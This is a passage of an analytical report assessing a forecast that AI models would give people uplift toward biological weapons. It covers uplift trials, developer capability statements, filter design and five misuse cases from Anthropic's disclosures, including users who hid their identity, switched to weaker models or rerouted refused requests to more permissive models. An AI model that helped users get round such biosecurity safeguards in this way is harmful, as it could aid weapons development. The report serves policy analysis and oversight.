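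The wider range of capable people in Amodei's forecast could include both complete beginners and people with half the necessary training, so the forecast doesn't settle which group to study. Hong and colleagues looked for a larger benefit from AI among participants with more biology experience but found no clear difference in the cell culture task (p = 0.27). This is weak evidence about people with real training, because even the most experienced participants were nearly beginners.

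No published wet-lab trial compares trained people with and without AI. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 improved the efficiency of a cloning procedure 79-fold, so a model can contribute to skilled work. But the result covers only one procedure and doesn't measure how much a model helps a typical scientist. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which researchers used AI a great deal but got less help from it in the laboratory.

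Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but acknowledges these trials will be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define in original research than in a standard procedure. Experts also vary so much that two small groups would be hard to compare. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order. For now, most of the controlled evidence about trained people comes from planning studies that AI companies run on their own models.

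## What have developers found in their own models, and has anyone misused them?

Anthropic's published findings moved a long way towards its chief executive's forecast between March 2025 and September 2026. At the start, the company thought its models fell short of the level that would call for stronger safeguards. By the end, it was stopping customers from using its most capable public model for professional biology. Anthropic sometimes reported that a model had a dangerous ability and sometimes only that the company could no longer rule one out.

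### From "some uplift" to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) came out in March, four months before the forecast window opened. It describes small studies in which people tried to work out on paper how to acquire a biological weapon. Some participants were Anthropic employees, and others came through an outside company, Sepal AI. The newest model gave "some amount of uplift to novices" compared with people who had no model. But even the best plan written with a model contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

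Anthropic also asked experts to probe the model. Some found that its answers showed more knowledge of certain aspects of weapons work than before, while others thought the plans it produced had too many critical failures for an attack to succeed. The company concluded that its models could not "reliably guide" a malicious novice through key practical steps.

Amodei had told the Senate much the same 20 months earlier, when he said models could fill in some of the steps "incompletely and unreliably". Yet the same post reported that, within a year, Claude had gone from scoring below expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test to scoring comfortably above them. A model could evidently beat specialists on troubleshooting questions even though the people using it still wrote plans that would fail.

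The uplift is hard to interpret. Anthropic's employees probably use Claude much better than most novices would, which could exaggerate the benefit. The participants also used several versions of the model, including one that Anthropic had designed to refuse less often.

The results for the next generation were clearer. In the planning trials that Anthropic described in September 2025, people using Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, got "much higher scores" and produced plans with substantially fewer critical failures than people with only the internet. The text of Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of participants, so readers can't judge how easily chance could have produced the gap.

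Anthropic had released Opus 4 that May under AI Safety Level 3, a stronger set of protections in its policy. These included filters that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous material. The company called the decision precautionary, saying it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific or technical background develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

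Anthropic had also run a small wet-lab trial in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic procedures, and saw no sign of uplift. Uplift would have been hard to detect with so few people, especially since everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic took the participants' success as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people thought. It then co-sponsored a much larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, which also helped fund the Active Site trial.

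### What "cannot rule out" means

Anthropic stopped short of claiming that Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold when it announced its decision on the model. Suppose a company will strengthen its safeguards if a model at least doubles a novice's chance of success. The table shows three invented trial results.

| Success rate with the model divided by the rate without it | Plausible range | What the company can conclude |
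|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.6 | The model is below the threshold |
| 1.6 | 0.7 to 3.7 | The company cannot rule out that the model is above the threshold |
| 4.0 | 2.5 to 6.4 | The model has crossed the threshold |

The middle result could come from a dangerous model, or from a harmless one tested with too few people. The Active Site trial also could not rule out a doubling, even though slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it.

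"Cannot rule out" is therefore a sensible standard for deciding on safeguards, because it requires the developer to show that a model is safe, but it is a poor one for scoring a forecast. Amodei predicted that models would have an ability, and a developer's failure to prove that a model lacks it doesn't make his forecast correct.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its models, describes Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "well below the threshold" for giving a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research. This doesn't contradict the decision of May 2025, which was about people with basic training. But quoting only one of the two statements could make the same model sound either harmless or alarming.

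### The models of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, nine months into the forecast window, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two weeks later. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a review by a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, summarises the system cards published with the models. The two companies reached roughly the same conclusion, that their models could give meaningful uplift to people with some technical background, but not the equivalent of expert help in developing new catastrophic weapons.

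Mythos Preview also solved 30% of the problems that a panel of specialists could not solve on a new bioinformatics benchmark. Anthropic did not make the model generally available, although NTI considers its hacking abilities much more striking than its abilities in biology.

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that the cybersecurity and biology abilities of such models "pose a substantial risk of uplift". Amodei had warned the Senate of "a substantial risk" almost three years earlier.

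Anthropic was more direct in August, when *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) described capability assessments showing that the model "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor. Anthropic explained that uplift meant capabilities the actor "could not find anywhere else". It added that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks and give operational support on others.

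This is the closest Anthropic has come to saying its forecast was correct. The post appeared two weeks after the forecast period ended, but Fable 5 was released during that period. Even so, "significant uplift" is a lower standard than "all the missing pieces".

Anthropic sounded less certain a month later, in its September report on misuse. It described its older models as unable to help sophisticated users much, but wrote that for "today's models" the evidence was no longer certain and "we cannot make that same assurance". This is hard to reconcile with the August post, in which Anthropic described an ability it had found rather than one it couldn't exclude. The two statements may be about different models, since "today's models" could include some less capable than Fable 5.

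| Date | Models | Who might benefit | Conclusion | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Novices | "Some amount of uplift", but plans that would fail | Below the threshold |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | People with basic technical training | "Could no longer confidently rule out" uplift | Cannot rule out |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | People with some technical background | Meaningful uplift, in NTI's summary | Has the ability |
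| June 2026 | Mythos-class models, including Fable 5 | Malicious actors | "Pose a substantial risk of uplift" | A risk, with no stated probability |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Malicious actors | "Could provide significant uplift" | Has the ability |
| September 2026 | "Today's models" | Sophisticated users | "Cannot make that same assurance" | Cannot rule out |

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. The company called this a precaution and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, it acted because it could not rule out the risk. The summary of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 was firmer, and OpenAI has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" too.

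Anthropic and OpenAI also gave their first precautionary warnings within about two months of each other, around the start of the forecast window. This lends some support to Amodei's timing, but the companies were watching the same public benchmarks and each other. Once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, OpenAI would have found it awkward to release a similar model without doing the same.

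### What outsiders can check

The companies now publish much more than Anthropic told the Senate in 2023. One of Anthropic's risk reports has a chapter on the production of known chemical and biological weapons, which covers what the company's models can do and how it tries to prevent misuse. Government institutes in the United States and Britain tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release, and Anthropic used their analysis when deciding which safeguards the model needed. SecureBio publishes some of its own results.

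Anthropic's 2025 posts describe how the planning trials worked and which group did better, but leave out the plans and the full grading rubric. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the trials because Anthropic gives the version of Claude without safeguards only to trusted parties. The August post on Fable 5 states that the model could provide significant uplift but doesn't describe a trial or give a number, which makes the most important conclusion one of the hardest to check.

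OpenAI keeps some of its evidence private. In a passage Turner quotes, it explains that publishing what the two pandemic experts found when they tested GPT-6.2 Astra could draw attention to harmful biological insights, a reason Anthropic would recognise. The experts' reassuring verdict rests on private evidence, so it deserves the same caution as an alarming one would.

A test is sometimes better when its answers are secret. OpenAI's Bio-Probe measures whether a model can predict which biological hypotheses an experiment will support. It uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet published, so the model can't have learned the answers from their papers. If the academics eventually publish, others can check the answers, which nobody can do with Gryphon's questions from 2023.

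The developers also have mixed motives. A company that reports a dangerous ability makes its model sound impressive and strengthens the case for the regulation it supports. But Anthropic annoyed paying customers by restricting Fable 5, which it would be unlikely to do for publicity alone. The restriction is better evidence of what the company believes than the wording of its posts, though the belief could still be wrong.

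### The guardrail condition in practice

Amodei's forecast was about a world without appropriate guardrails, so the fairest test is what models can do with their safeguards off. Anthropic removed them for the 2025 planning trials and found a large improvement in people's plans. But according to NTI, the company judged that its precautions made the catastrophic biological risk from Mythos Preview "very low but not negligible". These findings are consistent with the situation Amodei implied in his testimony, in which models have acquired a dangerous ability and safeguards keep most people from using it.

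Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, including ones that were almost certainly harmless. A less capable model, Claude Opus 5, answered the blocked questions instead. In August the company narrowed the filter, which cut the number of questions sent to Opus 5 by about 85%. Fable 5 could then help people understand laboratory results or study biology, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

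We can infer almost nothing about safety from the 85% figure. Suppose people ask a million biology questions, 100 of them dangerous, and the original filter blocks all million. After the update, it blocks 150,000. The number of blocked questions falls by 85% if those include all 100 dangerous ones, and by 85.01% if the new filter blocks the same harmless questions but misses every dangerous one. Anthropic reported that the new filter would still "generally" catch harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve either good or harmful ends), but didn't say in the post how often it fails.

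SecureBio, an outside group, was unsure how well GPT-5.5's safeguards would withstand attempts to bypass them. NTI notes reports that people gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview within days of its announcement, even though Anthropic had offered it only to selected partners.

A larger problem is that one company's safeguards don't apply to other companies' models. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of secretly training their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. A model trained this way doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic's researchers found that it can gain dangerous biological abilities even if the copied answers contain little biology.

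Anthropic has a commercial reason to object to rivals copying its product, and it gives no data for the claim about biology. But the claim is plausible, because a model that reasons better in general should also reason better about biology. If the claim is right, Anthropic could block every dangerous question to Claude and the ability to answer them could still spread to other companies' models.

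Amodei had asked Congress for mandatory tests, but by July 2026 the safeguards on advanced models were still mostly voluntary, and only some developers had adopted them. If models turned out not to have the ability he predicted, his guardrail condition couldn't easily explain why the forecast was wrong. If they did have it, the safeguards on the leading closed models would help to explain why so few people had used it.

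### Five cases of possible misuse

In the same report, published on 10 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned accounts in these cases and shared its findings on the first one with government authorities and other AI developers. It knew of no other private company that had published such evidence from its own platform. The report as a whole covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026.

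The accusation is narrower than some of the coverage suggested. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic wrote that it did "not assert that they intended harm". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* was more careful, reporting that Anthropic had withheld the scientists' names and countries partly because it was uncertain about their aims.

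| Case | The research | What Claude did | Did the safeguards block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Making a virus more harmful, at a military research institute | Edited write-ups of the research, and wrote software for a platform that gave scientists access to AI models | Yes for the original grant application, but not for the later editing |
| 2 | Studying how an animal virus adapts to mammals | Helped to design studies, analyse data and write up the work | Yes on stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones |
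| 3 | Studying how a family of viruses disables immune defences | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | No |
| 4 | Cataloguing and redesigning venom toxins, with new medicines as the stated aim | Helped to build the catalogue and the design software | Mostly not |
| 5 | Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and with deliberately vague progress reports | Mostly not |

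All five projects could have peaceful purposes. Scientists may alter a virus to learn which natural mutations to watch for, and toxins have led to useful medicines. Anthropic became more suspicious because the users hid their location or identity and were in countries where it doesn't offer its services. This shows that they knew they weren't supposed to have access to Claude, but not that they wanted a weapon, since a scientist doing ordinary cancer research in one of those countries would also have to hide.

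Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 separate research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five cases it published were among the most notable it had found, so they are weak evidence of how biologists in those countries normally use AI.

### Did AI make a difference?

Anthropic explicitly estimated the uplift only in the second case, where it judged the benefit "limited" and described it as mainly clerical help with data analysis, study ideas and design. But choosing a study's design isn't clerical work in the usual sense. The researcher also exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, so they evidently found the models worth using, even though these were weak by 2026 standards.

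In the third and more impressive case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. Opus 5 is also the model that answers when Fable 5's filter blocks a biology question. Anthropic's filter allowed the application because the research was explicitly about weakening a virus. The same knowledge could help someone who wanted to strengthen one, and no filter can predict from one document what a scientist will do years later.

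A specialist at a high-containment laboratory could have written the application without Claude, probably over some weeks. The hour of work with Claude saved time on paperwork for a project that might never receive funding. Claude did help, but far less than if it had enabled someone to do science they couldn't otherwise do.

In the last two cases, the filters let most of the work through by design. Anthropic had built them to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these users were specialists working on new molecules. The company concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. Such checks would help, but they would also favour well-known universities and firms over independent researchers and small laboratories in poorer countries.

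Bans had limited effect. In the first case, Anthropic removed every account it could link to the platform in May, but the operator was back within days and then set up the platform to send requests that Claude would refuse to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic had blocked the original grant application, but the research continued. This is an example of why Amodei wanted rules for every developer.

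None of the five cases tests the central worry of July 2023, that AI would let many more people carry out an attack. The scientists already had training, and most appear to have had institutional support. None of them used Mythos or Fable, the models for which Anthropic makes its strongest claims about uplift. Direct support for the forecast would require a case in which someone with little training made real progress because of a model. The report contains no such case, perhaps because the safeguards work against beginners, because few beginners try, or because Anthropic left simpler attempts out of a collection of notable ones.

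The public also has to trust Anthropic's account, because outsiders cannot examine the messages and journalists cannot ask the scientists for their side without knowing which institutions were involved. Withholding the institutions' names was fair to people who may have done nothing wrong. But the disclosure is another case of private evidence, and it comes from a company that uses it to argue for particular policies. It would be more convincing if a government that received the underlying material confirmed the main facts.

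Anthropic presented the cases as evidence of state-linked researchers routinely evading its controls to do work that could be dangerous, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

### What security officials have said

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned in his annual public speech on 13 October 2026 that AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons (CNA, 2026). According to EconoTimes, he also acknowledged that what he feared had not yet happened.

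MI5 had set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre that year, which draws on the AI Security Institute and other agencies. McCallum therefore had intelligence about people's intentions that no AI company has, and he had no product to sell. But "could change the stakes" is even vaguer than the warnings of 2023, and the coverage includes no date or supporting evidence.

*Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) quotes his list of the threats Britain faces "at scale": arson, sabotage, cyber-attacks, coercion and violence. Biological weapons are not on the list, which is consistent with a danger that officials expect but have not yet seen.

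American intelligence agencies made a more definite claim about states in their 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites. They judged that several states probably maintain active programmes for offensive biological and chemical weapons. Such programmes would have the staff and laboratories to use a capable model well, but the statement that AI could accelerate them is Anthropic's, not part of the agencies' claim.

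*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation. Seventy percent thought that AI either already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would within two to three years. The figure combines the two answers, so we can't tell how many thought AI had already increased the risk. If most of the 70% expected the increase later, they were placing the danger as far ahead in September 2026 as Amodei had in July 2023.

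Neither Anthropic nor McCallum, in the accounts of his speech, reported that anyone had carried out a biological attack with AI's help. Officials might keep a foiled plot secret, and investigators might never learn that an attacker had used a chatbot, particularly a downloaded model that leaves no record with a company. A large attack would be much harder to miss, but hardly anyone expected one by now. The forecasters who predicted the Active Site results thought a major human-caused outbreak very unlikely even in 2028.
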